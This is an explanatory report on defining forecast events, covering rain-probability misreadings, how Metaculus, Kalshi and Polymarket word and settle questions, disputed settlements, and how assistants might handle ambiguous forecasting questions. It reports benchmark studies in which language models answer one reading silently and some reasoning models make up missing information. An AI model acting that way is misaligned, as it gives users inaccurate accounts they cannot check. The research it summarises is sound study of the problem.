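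An assistant has an advantage over a broadcaster, who must give everyone the same number, because it may know what the user is planning. If it also knows that there is a 60% chance of showers and that they would cover half the county, it can tell someone planning a picnic in one park that the chance of rain there is 30%. It can tell someone with crews on roofs across the county that the chance of rain somewhere in the county is 60%. But an assistant's record on one event is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. In the St Louis experiment, forecasters who were well calibrated for rain at one point were not well calibrated for rain anywhere in an area.

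The exact percentages in these surveys are of little use outside weather. Rain has a duration and an extent, so people can easily take 30% as a share of the day or the region. They are unlikely to misread a 20% chance of a late flight this way, but they could make the same mistake whenever the outcome can itself be a share of something. For example, a user who hears that there is "a 30% chance of job cuts at your company" might think that 30% of the jobs will be cut.

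Replacing the number with a word would not avoid the problem, since verbal forecasts did no better in Eugene. Words also add uncertainty about the probability itself. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche.

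The public has also had a much better chance to learn what a rain forecast means than it will have with most of an assistant's probabilities. The official American definition of the event has stayed much the same for decades, and people still struggle with it. An assistant may discuss a flight in one answer and a medical test in the next, each with its own threshold and time window, so users can't learn one definition and apply it everywhere.

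Unlike readers of a printed forecast, users can ask an assistant what it means, but they may not realise that they need to. Gigerenzer and colleagues found that many people felt they knew what a chance of rain was until they tried to explain it. One 74-year-old New Yorker compared it to pornography, which "you can't define", though "you know it when you see it".

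## How forecasting platforms define an event, and how the definitions fail

Forecasting platforms define new events in writing every day and later have to settle each one as yes or no, whereas weather services define one rain event and use it for decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column from January 2026, put the number of new events at about a thousand a month for Polymarket and nearly five thousand for Kalshi. People can lose money or reputation over the answers, so they soon find any gaps in the definitions.

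Metaculus scores forecasters on the probabilities they state. Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that normally pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Most readers take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance of the event.

### From a loose question to a precise one

Anyone with a Metaculus account can propose a question, and volunteer moderators review it before it opens. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* and the moderators' approval checklist amount to a procedure for specifying an event. Suppose someone in the United States who is thinking of changing jobs asks, "Will unemployment get bad next year?"

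The author first has to define the terms. "Unemployment" could mean the national rate, the rate in one state or job losses in one industry. The national rate also has several official versions. The best-known version counts people without a job who have recently looked for one, while a broader one adds some people who have stopped looking and part-time workers who want full-time work but can't get it. The author picks the best-known version, adjusted for seasonal swings.

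"Bad" needs a threshold, say 5%, and the author has to state whether exactly 5% counts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the rate to one decimal place, so a month at exactly 5.0% is quite possible, and "more than 5%" would mean 5.1% or higher. In Polymarket's automatic markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will go up or down, an unchanged price counts as "up". With an extreme threshold, a few unusual cases can determine the answer. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of asking when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs. The answer might be very different for 99.999%, because machines could remain unable to do a few unusual jobs for uninteresting reasons.

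The author also has to choose between at least 5% in any one month, an average of at least 5% over the year, and at least 5% in December. The first is at least as probable as either of the others, because a year that meets either of them must include a month at 5% or more.

Metaculus asks for absolute dates, such as "2027" instead of "next year", because people may read a question years after someone wrote it. It also asks for a time zone, and assumes Coordinated Universal Time if the author gives none. The time zone hardly matters for a monthly statistic, but the publication date does. The bureau normally reports December's rate in January, so it is unclear whether a question about the rate "reaching 5% by December 31, 2027" includes December's rate. The author should name the months that count and set the question to resolve after the last figure is published.

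The resolution source is the bureau's monthly jobs report. Moderators check whether the author wants to forecast what a source will publish or the truth the source is supposed to track. Metaculus assumes the truth unless the author says otherwise. Here the author chooses the first figure the bureau publishes for each month, so later revisions can't change the answer.

The source might also disappear. A government shutdown could stop the bureau from collecting a month's data, or a future government could end the survey. Metaculus tells question authors to name fallback sources. If they don't, its administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one.

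Question writers then apply the clarity test, which Metaculus calls the clairvoyance test. If a question can't pass, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several that can. In its example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" becomes separate questions about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will stop being the main reserve currency, and whether US public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. A clairvoyant could answer each of these, though none captures decline by itself. The person changing jobs might also want a second question about layoffs in their own industry.

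Finally, the headline should be no stronger or weaker than the criteria. "Will there be a jobs crisis in 2027?" is too strong for a single month at 5.0%, and "Will unemployment rise in 2027?" is too weak. The finished question might be:

> Will the US unemployment rate reach 5.0% in 2027? The answer is yes if the first seasonally adjusted national rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes for any month of 2027 is at least 5.0%. Months with no published rate do not count. If the bureau permanently stops publishing the rate, the rate's official successor replaces it. If there is none, Metaculus annuls the question.

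Even with this definition, the question settles as yes if the bureau publishes 5.0% by mistake and corrects it to 4.9% an hour later.

The checklist also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as one about when a losing presidential candidate will concede. People under pressure often choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over whether those words count.

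### Who decides the answer

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can settle a question. They follow the written criteria whenever possible and treat the background text as context. If nobody can establish what happened, they settle the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or an assumption behind the question has failed, they annul it. Nobody receives a score in either case. Before clarifying an open question, Metaculus considers whether the change would be unfair to people who have already made forecasts. For its most important questions, it names a person or group in advance to decide the answer.

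Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), settles its own markets. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that each contract's terms give the rules and the source for settling it, and that the company applies them after the contract expires. *ENTITYOUTCOME*, its template for sports contracts, ranks the acceptable sources, starting with the sport's governing body, and excludes revisions made after the contract expires.

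According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, a committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding decision in a dispute. Kalshi can also settle a market at its last traded price if it thinks the outcome can't be resolved, and traders have no independent body to appeal to. In January 2026, though, Kalshi admitted that it had wrongly settled markets on how many games American football teams would win, and it paid the rightful winners. The complaints had become very public by then, according to Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*

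Polymarket mostly relies on its users to settle markets. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market settles on that outcome. Anyone who objects must post a bond of the same size, and a new round of proposals begins. If there is a second objection, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome after a day or two of debate. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

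UMA holders who vote for the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so they have a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to choose. Astral Codex Ten argues that this answer is usually the correct one, because strangers can converge on it most easily. Polymarket can also publish a clarification, which voters usually treat as authoritative, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*.

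The process for settling Polymarket markets by vote has failed at least once. In February 2025, voters decided that an apparent minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States did not count as an agreement. In March, people who held "yes" contracts tried again when Polymarket's staff were away and few people were voting. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched to "yes", which is how the market settled.

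| | Metaculus | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally settles a question | Site administrators | The company | Any user who posts a bond, if nobody objects |
| Who decides a dispute | Site administrators | The company, or a committee of its board | UMA holders, by vote |
| What can happen if the rules don't fit the facts | Annulment, with no scores | Settlement at the last traded price | A clarification from Polymarket, then a vote |

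### When the headline and the rules differ

In Kalshi's market *Will total US debt be above $38T at the end of 2025?* (2025), the headline and the rules differed slightly. The headline refers to the end of the year, but the rules required the debt to be above $38 trillion "in Q4 2025", which could mean any day from October to December. The rules also named FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, as the source, while Kalshi's note on the outcome cites the Treasury's figure for December 31. The debt was above $38 trillion on that day, so the answer was yes under either reading.

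Polymarket had a market with the same threshold and more careful rules, which Struct's *Will US national debt surpass 38 trillion in 2025* reproduces. The debt had to pass $38 trillion at some point before 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on December 31, 2025. Polymarket would check this against the Treasury's page, or another credible source if that page became unavailable.

This is a different event from the one in Kalshi's headline. If the debt had passed $38 trillion in November and fallen back below it by New Year's Eve, Polymarket's answer would have been yes, but the answer to Kalshi's headline would have been no. The chance of passing a level at some point during a period is never lower than the chance of being above it at the end, so the two prices could differ even if every trader had the same forecast of the debt.

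A student-debt market at Kalshi had a much wider gap between its title and its rules. In a filing with the CFTC, Kalshi called the contract "Will student loan debt be forgiven?", but under the rules only executive orders and bills that became law counted. On August 24, 2022, President Biden announced a plan to forgive student debt. Kalshi then told traders that forgiveness by other means, such as a presidential memo or a Department of Education rule, would not count. If the debt was forgiven that way, the market would stay open until January 2023 and settle as no. The company apologised for the confusion.

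Kalshi's rulebook defined "broad-based" forgiveness at length, with many examples. But the trouble came from the legal form of the forgiveness, which a borrower has little reason to care about.

A market's title can also leave out part of the event. Event Horizon's *Why Is Kalshi Saying A School District Is The Source* describes a Kalshi market on whether Linda Yaccarino would leave as chief executive of X, the social network. Yaccarino left, but the market stayed open because the full rules also required the company to hire a successor. Kalshi then changed the title. Readers of the original title would have taken the price as the probability that she would leave, but it was the probability that she would leave and be replaced, which can't be higher.

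### When the source and the world differ

Naming a source prevents some arguments, but it also makes the source part of the event. Gil describes an early market on Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one in time, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to comment on intelligence matters, so the market settled as no. Gil doesn't think the rule was an obvious mistake, since the department's statements were normally a good guide to whether a launch had happened.

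A Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in Ukraine, failed in the opposite direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that Polymarket used maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle the market. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket settled the market as yes, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the false edit "unapproved".

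An event can also happen before a question's deadline but be reported only afterwards. Polymarket's contract on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by May 31, 2026 settled as no, although the company later disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin within the window. Question writers have to specify whether the sale or the disclosure must come before the deadline, and how long the platform will wait for news.

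A platform can settle a market before the final figure is out, as Kalshi did with its market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience. The rules called for settlement when a major news source published viewing figures. The *New York Times* published a number soon after the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher number the next day. Kalshi kept to the first number, so people who had correctly forecast the final figure lost.

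Metaculus's default of forecasting the truth would have helped in Myrnohrad, where almost nobody doubted the facts. It helps less when a source is the only evidence. A dispute unresolved in December 2026 concerns wallets thought to belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified creator of bitcoin. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that the rules count activity in wallets that Arkham, a data company, attributes to Nakamoto. Nobody can easily check those attributions, so traders are partly betting on how Arkham labels wallets.

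### The cultured meat bet

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mostly of cultured animal product (grown from animal cells) for under $100. The bet specified a price, a deadline and a minimum share of cultured product, which made it much clearer than most predictions. But Gil reports that near the end of 2021 it was still quite unclear who had won.

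The main candidate was a chicken nugget that went on sale in Singapore on December 19, 2020. According to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*, the nugget was about 70% cultured meat, and a private members' club called 1880 sold two nugget dishes for about $17. It easily met the conditions on price and content, but a members' club may not be a restaurant in the sense the two men meant. By October 2021 the club had taken the nuggets off the menu because of production delays, though it hoped to bring them back by the end of the year. The post reports failed attempts to buy some, both from the restaurant and by delivery.

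The dispute over "regularly" was partly about the time window. A few months on the menu might be enough if the bet required regular sales at some time before the end of 2021, but a dish that was off the menu in October probably failed if the bet required regular sales leading up to the deadline. The meaning of "sell" also mattered, because another candidate, a test kitchen run by the company Supermeat, at first gave its cultured meat away. The two men needed an arbiter, who was still unsure of the decision after making it.

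Metaculus had a simpler question on the same subject, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017). Its forecasters gave a 73% chance, and it settled as yes on the day the nuggets went on sale in Singapore. The bet needed an arbiter a year later. The word "regularly" brought the bet closer to what people want to know about a new food, which is whether they can buy it, but the two men had not specified how often or for how long.

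### A single disputed word

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has mostly worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion and vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would wear one, according to Astral Codex Ten. He appeared in a formal jacket that most news organisations would not call a suit, and UMA voters decided that it did not count. Over the next few months he wore similar outfits, and reporters began to call them suits. Voters then had to choose between their own precedent and the media's current consensus. They switched sides several times before settling on no.

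A clairvoyant with a perfect photograph of every outfit still couldn't have answered, because people disagreed about whether Zelensky's outfit was a suit, not about what he wore. A menswear writer told *Wired* that it met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. The rules would have passed the clarity test if they had required a jacket with lapels and matching trousers. Instead they relied on how the media described the clothes, and those descriptions changed.

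Two platforms can also treat the same disputed word differently. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced on a porch on the halftime show set, but it was unclear whether she was singing along. Fortune (2026) reports that traders had wagered more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform, and more than $10 million on a Polymarket contract. Kalshi judged it ambiguous whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last prices before it paused trading, 26 cents for yes and 74 cents for no. On Polymarket, a user proposed yes as the answer and other users disputed it. One Kalshi trader who held "yes" complained to the CFTC and sought $3,700.

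Kalshi's settlement did not assign the event an outcome of 1 or 0, so forecasts of it cannot be given a Brier score. A forecaster could have been right on one platform and received no answer on the other, even though the facts were the same.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports a June 2026 dispute over whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of "permanent" peace. Even a market on whether someone will say a given word can need a ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Face a Growing Problem With Language Rules* (2026) opens with a Kalshi market on whether a football announcer would say "turf". The announcer said a player "turfs him up", or something close to it, and the price of "yes" jumped from 25 cents.

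### The letter and the spirit

In disputes like these, a platform has to choose between the exact wording of a question and what its author evidently meant. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters read the text and agree to let it decide their score. If an administrator later resolves the question according to an unwritten purpose, a forecaster can score badly despite having read the text carefully. The forecasts also become less informative, because people have been answering different questions.

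Gil adds that if forecasters can't predict how an arbiter will rule, they have to forecast the ruling as well as the event. Some will find this too risky or too dull and stay away. A corrupt arbiter could also bet on a question and then settle it for profit, and vague wording makes this easier.

The argument for resolving a question by its spirit is that people ask questions to learn something, and the wording can miss it. Parallel Forecast cites a question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would cause loss of life. The question's writer presumably cared about conflict over the disputed waters, but a fatal accident in which a battleship ran over a fishing boat would also have resolved it as yes. No writer can foresee every such case. Adding rules also makes a question harder to read and can leave the headline further from the event that determines the answer.

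Gil suggests that if it is hard to write rules that are both clear and faithful to a market's purpose, some vagueness may be useful, provided that everyone trusts the arbiter. But people often disagree about the purpose too. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* acknowledges that the "spirit of the market" is clear in some disputes and debatable in others. The purpose of the Zelensky market, for example, might have been to find out whether he would break his vow, or whether he would dress formally enough to satisfy his critics.

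Applying a definition literally still requires judgement. Polymarket defined an "invasion" of Venezuela as a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of the country. On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the US government announced that it would "run the country". Polymarket settled the market as "no" because the operation did not seem aimed at controlling territory. That reading is defensible, but it depends on the government's intent, which outsiders had to guess.

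A reasonable compromise is to use the purpose to choose between readings that the text allows, but never to override clear text. Under this rule, the student-debt market resolves to no if the forgiveness comes by memo, even if that seems unfair. The arbiter of the cultured meat bet can consider what the two men wanted to find out. The rule won't end all disputes, because people also disagree about when a text is clear.

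Kalshi took another approach after Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, died in early 2026. It applied its rules as written but compensated some of the people misled by how it had presented the market. The market on Khamenei's removal from power had an exception for death, so Kalshi settled it at the last price before he died. It then refunded all fees and reimbursed people who had bought contracts after the death. DL News reports that Kalshi's chief executive insisted the rules had never changed but admitted the company should update how it presented such markets. In March, Kalshi wrote the exception into its general rulebook, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*.

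Resolving a question by the letter of its rules seems better for scoring forecasters, who can read the rules before they take part, but it can be worse for people who only want to use the forecast. Gil points out that when forecasters foresee a gap between the rules and the question's purpose, they forecast the outcome under the rules, which is less useful to the person who asked. When they don't foresee the gap, they lose points or money, but the person who asked still gets a useful forecast. The gap in the North Korea market seems to have been unforeseen, because traders had apparently assumed that the Pentagon would confirm any launch.

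### When an assistant repeats a market price

Someone who gets a market price from an AI assistant is in the position of Gil's question-asker, and usually hasn't seen the market's rules. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), whose author runs an AI forecasting company, notes that mainstream media increasingly cite Polymarket and that many people already get implicit forecasts from chatbots. An assistant can therefore pick up a price from a news story that left out the rules.

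EconoTimes' *Kalshi Odds Put U.S. Debt at $45 Trillion Under President Donald Trump* (2026) gives a probability above 85% and describes the contract as a bet on whether the debt will reach that level under Trump. A user might reasonably want to know which measure of debt counts, who reports it and what happens if Trump leaves office early. The brokerage app Robinhood gave more detail for the earlier $38 trillion market. Its page *Will total US debt be above $38T at the end of 2025* showed a price of 88 cents and then the short rule about the fourth quarter, but the full terms were elsewhere. An assistant that copied only the title and the price would have left out both the short rule and the full terms.

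A market's settlement rules can move a contract's price far from the probability a user wants. Suppose a user asks for the chance that a country's elderly leader will be out of power by December. Forecasters agree on a 10% chance that the leader will resign or be overthrown and a 20% chance that the leader will die in office first, so the answer is 30%. Now suppose that a market on the leader's exit has Kalshi's exception for death, which settles contracts at the last price before the death, and that the price stays at *p* until any death occurs. A contract pays $1 if the leader resigns or is overthrown, *p* if the leader dies in office, and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is 0.10 + 0.20*p*. A fair price equals the expected value, so *p* is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5 cents. An assistant that reported a 12.5% chance would be giving less than half the correct probability, even though the traders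 had priced the contract correctly.

Narrow criteria can have a similar effect on Metaculus. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* criticizes a question on civil war in the United States that requires at least 500 combat deaths within six months, and only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act, a law on using troops at home. The probability on that question can be low even when the chance of violence that many users would call a civil war is much higher.

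Similar markets on different platforms can settle under different conditions. The blockchain company Monad describes two markets on a US bitcoin reserve, priced at 37% on Kalshi and 51% on Polymarket. It attributes the gap to Kalshi's stricter conditions, though differences between the traders could also have contributed. Kalshi's conditions aren't stricter in every case, however. If the president signed a bill on December 31 but the government held no bitcoin in its reserve that year, Monad expects that Kalshi's market would settle as yes and Polymarket's as no. An assistant shouldn't average the two prices, because they refer to different events.

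A good track record doesn't solve this problem. The *Asterisk* article found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but such studies measure accuracy by comparing prices with how the markets settled. A trader who gave a 5% chance that Zelensky would wear a suit did well by that measure because the market settled as "No", even if he did wear one.

Before repeating a market price, an assistant should read the contract's rules and compare the event they define with the one the user wants to know about. If the two are close enough for the user's decision, it can give the price and state the contract's event. If they aren't, it can still use the price as evidence for its own forecast, but it shouldn't present that forecast as the market's.

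## Choosing the event when the user's question leaves it open

Researchers who test AI forecasters usually give them a fully specified event. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of exercises for training and testing forecasting models, includes in its prompt the exact event, the source that will be used to judge the outcome, and the resolution date. A user who asks an assistant "Will there be a recession next year?" supplies none of these and may never have thought about them, so the assistant has to choose an event before it can give a probability.

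### Four ways to respond

When a question could refer to several events, the assistant can ask which one the user means, pick one and tell the user which, give separate numbers for several of them, or decline to give a number. It shouldn't pick an event without saying so, because the user then has no way to notice if it isn't the one they meant.

*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) ranks similar options for assistants that answer questions about Indian mutual funds. An assistant should first use what it already knows about the investor. If that doesn't settle what the question means, it should state the basis of its answer and name the alternatives that would change it. It should ask only when it has no basis for an answer, and decline when its data can't answer the question. For example, Indian fund companies sell each fund in two versions with the same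 portfolio but different fees. Over the same three years, one version of the HDFC Flexi Cap Fund returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%. An assistant that doesn't know which version the investor holds can give both figures with labels, so the investor can find the right one without another exchange.

The ranking puts clarifying questions low, which seems right for most forecasts. Asking is better when the user certainly knows a short fact that would settle which event they mean. For example, an assistant can't forecast whether "my flight" will be late without knowing which flight it is, and listing possible readings wouldn't help.

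An assistant should rarely need to decline to give a probability because a question leaves the event open. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of an AI agent that trades on Kalshi, describes a market on whether a certain model would be the "top-ranked" AI model on April 30, 2026. The market's rule named no leaderboard, so the researchers excluded it. They had little choice, since Kalshi would decide which leaderboard counted. An assistant can choose a leaderboard itself, name it, and give a forecast for it. It needs to decline only if it has no useful evidence about any reading of the question, or if no reading it can specify would serve the user.

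### A decision rule

The choice between these responses depends on what the user could have meant and what they might do with the answer. An assistant can work through it in four steps:

1. List the plausible readings, after checking the conversation and any records it can consult.
2. Weigh how likely the user is to mean each one.
3. Estimate the probability of the event under each reading.
4. Consider whether the differences between those probabilities would change what the user does.

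If the differences between possible readings of the question don't matter, the assistant should pick the most likely reading and state it. If the differences do matter, and two or three numbers cover the important readings, it should give those numbers. If there are too many important readings to list, or if a wrong guess would have serious consequences and the user can easily clarify, it should ask the user what they meant.

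The fourth step resembles Yadav and colleagues' materiality test, under which an open point is material only if settling it differently changes the answer by more than a set tolerance. A single tolerance works less well for probabilities. The difference between 25% and 28% rarely matters, but the difference between 1% and 4% could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to have an operation.

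The rule is based on an idea from decision theory, in which the value of information is how much it is expected to improve a decision. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow the same principle in conversation, and ask a clarifying question when their best available action risks a much worse result than the action they would choose if they knew everything.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a procedure called REVOIR. A language model generates several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then estimates how good an immediate answer would be, averaged over those possibilities. It also simulates the user's replies to a clarifying question and estimates how good the answer would be afterwards, minus a penalty for having to read and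 answer the question. The assistant asks the question only if the second estimate is higher.

The experiment tested REVOIR on household tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. But language models played all the users, so the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead.

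### "Will there be a recession next year?"

Suppose someone in the United States asks this in June. Two definitions of a recession are common. Journalists often use two successive quarters of falling real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation. Most American economists defer to a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. The committee looks for a significant decline across the economy that lasts more than a few months, and considers employment and incomes as well as output.

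The definitions sometimes give different results. The committee dated a recession from March to November 2001, although GDP did not fall for two successive quarters that year, according to current figures. In 2022 the first official figures showed GDP falling for two successive quarters, but the committee declared no recession.

"Next year" could mean the next calendar year or the next twelve months. With two definitions and two windows, the question has four readings. Suppose the assistant's forecasts for them are as follows (all the figures are invented):

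| What counts as a recession | Next twelve months | Next calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| The committee dates a recession as starting in the period | 25% | 28% |
| Real GDP falls in two successive quarters of the period | 15% | 17% |

The assistant then weighs the readings. It gives the calendar year a weight of 85%, because that is what "next year" usually means, and the committee's definition 70%, because a user who names no definition probably means whatever economists would call a recession. If the two choices are independent, the committee's definition with the calendar year gets 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%. The GDP definition with the calendar year gets about 26%, and the two twelve-month readings get about 11% and 5%.

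These weights are for choosing which events to forecast. Using them to average the four forecasts would be a mistake. The result, about 24%, is the chance that whatever the user meant will happen, and even a clairvoyant couldn't tell whether that will happen without first asking the user what they meant.

The best response depends on the user's plans. Suppose the user wants to leave a job to start a business, but would wait if the chance of a recession were 20% or more. The definition of a recession affects this decision, since the user would wait at 28% and go ahead at 17%. The window doesn't affect it, because both figures in each row are on the same side of 20%. The assistant can therefore choose the window itself and give a number for each definition. It should put the committee's definition first, because someone who might need to find another job has more reason to care about employment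 than about output alone.

If the user would wait only at 40% or higher, all four figures lead to the same decision, and one number with its definition is enough. One number is also enough if the user is just curious. But if the user mentions a contract that pays out "in a recession", the contract presumably defines the word, and the assistant should ask for that definition.

Whether the assistant should bring up the time window can also depend on the date. In December, the next twelve months and the next calendar year are almost the same period, so the assistant has no reason to distinguish them.

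The assistant often won't know what the user plans to do. If the forecasts for the likelier readings differ widely, it can take that as a sign that the choice might matter and give both numbers. The example also leaves out some readings. The committee usually announces the start of a recession months afterwards, so a recession that starts next year may not be official until the year after. The user might also be asking about a recession that is already under way when the year begins. An assistant can't list every variation, but it can use the weights and the gaps between forecasts to decide which to mention.

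### What models do now

Research on how models treat ambiguous questions mostly concerns facts rather than forecasts. Facts are easier to study because researchers can look up the right answer for each reading of a question. But a model fails in the same way on a forecast when it answers one of several possible questions without saying which.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 clear questions with one answer each and removed a key detail, such as the region or year. Human annotators checked that nobody could answer the new versions without more information. The researchers then gave these versions to five models. Llama 3.1 8B asked for clarification or pointed out the ambiguity 19 times, Qwen 2.5 14B did so four times, and Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 never did.

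The prompt partly explains these low rates. It told the models to reply in one sentence and provide only the answer, which discourages questions. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Four of the five models were small enough to download, and the fifth, GPT-4.1, is well behind today's leading assistants.

The researchers tested 16 measures of a model's uncertainty, including its stated confidence. On average, all 16 became worse at identifying bad answers when ambiguous questions were mixed in with clear ones. A model that settles on one reading of a question can answer it consistently and with apparent confidence. An assistant therefore can't rely on low confidence as a sign that a question is open, because when it says "90% sure", it may be answering a reading the user didn't intend.

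Models can often recognize ambiguity when asked to look for it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The models were again older ones, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and Qwen 2.5. If current assistants behave similarly, one that has just looked up a recession forecast may be less likely to ask what the user means by a recession.

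Yadav and colleagues tested more recent models and found large differences between them. In one study, a lookup tool returned a single, vaguely named figure that was not the one the user wanted. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B gave a wrong answer 96 times out of 126, compared with 7 out of 126 when the tool returned all the candidate figures with clear labels. For example, when asked how much new money investors had put into equity funds, GPT-4.1 gave the change in the funds' total value, which was 2.9 times as large. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, did no better than the first three, with 99 wrong answers. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 38, and in 88 of its 126 answers it pointed out the problem or asked a question. An assistant that repeats a recession probability from a news story could make the same mistake.

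The same team's second study gave eleven current models the returns for both versions of a fund, or for both a single investment and monthly ones, without specifying which the user meant. Two AI coders read the answers, and the researchers counted only those on which the coders agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned the ambiguity in all of their counted answers. Of the 713 counted answers that gave a figure, 149 used one reading without mentioning that there was a choice. Five models gave 140 of those 149 answers: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7, Qwen3.5-122B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick.

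The perfect result for the two best models calls for some caution because they were also the coders. If every disagreement between the coders counted as a silent choice, the rate could be as high as 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol on questions where they fetched the data with tools. The researchers also designed the questions to expose these failures, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

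When models chose a reading without telling the user, they often relied on a default that the user's words made doubtful. Some questions came from an investor who wrote that they had "been investing since 2021", which could easily mean monthly payments. All 81 agreed answers that chose between a single payment and regular payments without telling the user assumed a single payment. A forecasting assistant might similarly assume that everyone who asks about a recession lives in the United States.

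Some models now look for missing facts before answering. In the third study, the right answer depended on a fact in the investor's records, such as whether the investor lived in India. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without being asked and answered correctly in all 20 runs. When it works, looking up the fact is better than any of the four responses because it settles what the question means without troubling the user.

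An earlier paper, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer as asked. In one question, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight, which the prescribed dose depends on. A response counted as abstaining if it gave no definite answer, for example by asking for the weight or saying that the dose depends on it. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without it, and often made up the missing information.

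The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well out of date. The results from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that the best assistants have become much better at noticing open questions, though the tests are too different to measure the improvement. The problem with reasoning partly persists. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider what the user meant.

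### Listing and weighting the readings

The decision rule needs a list of readings with weights. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model can produce one. The model writes several versions of the question that resolve its ambiguity in different ways, then groups those that mean the same thing. For "When did the series The Office end?", versions about the American series would form one group and versions about the British series another. The model then weights each group by estimating how likely the user is to mean it, or by counting the versions in it.

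The method uses these weights to score how ambiguous the question is. The score is usually the entropy of the weights, which is zero if only one reading is plausible and rises as the weight spreads over more readings.

Earlier methods also had the model answer every clarified version of the question and measured how much the answers varied. Nahum and colleagues argue that this step is often unnecessary and can mislead. If each reading has its own answer, the answers add no information beyond the list of readings. A model with little information may give the same guess for every reading, which hides the ambiguity. A model may also answer two equivalent versions differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. Repeated guesses could easily hide ambiguity in forecasts too. If a model's only information is one widely quoted recession forecast of 30%, it might give 30% for all four readings,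 making it seem that the definition doesn't matter.

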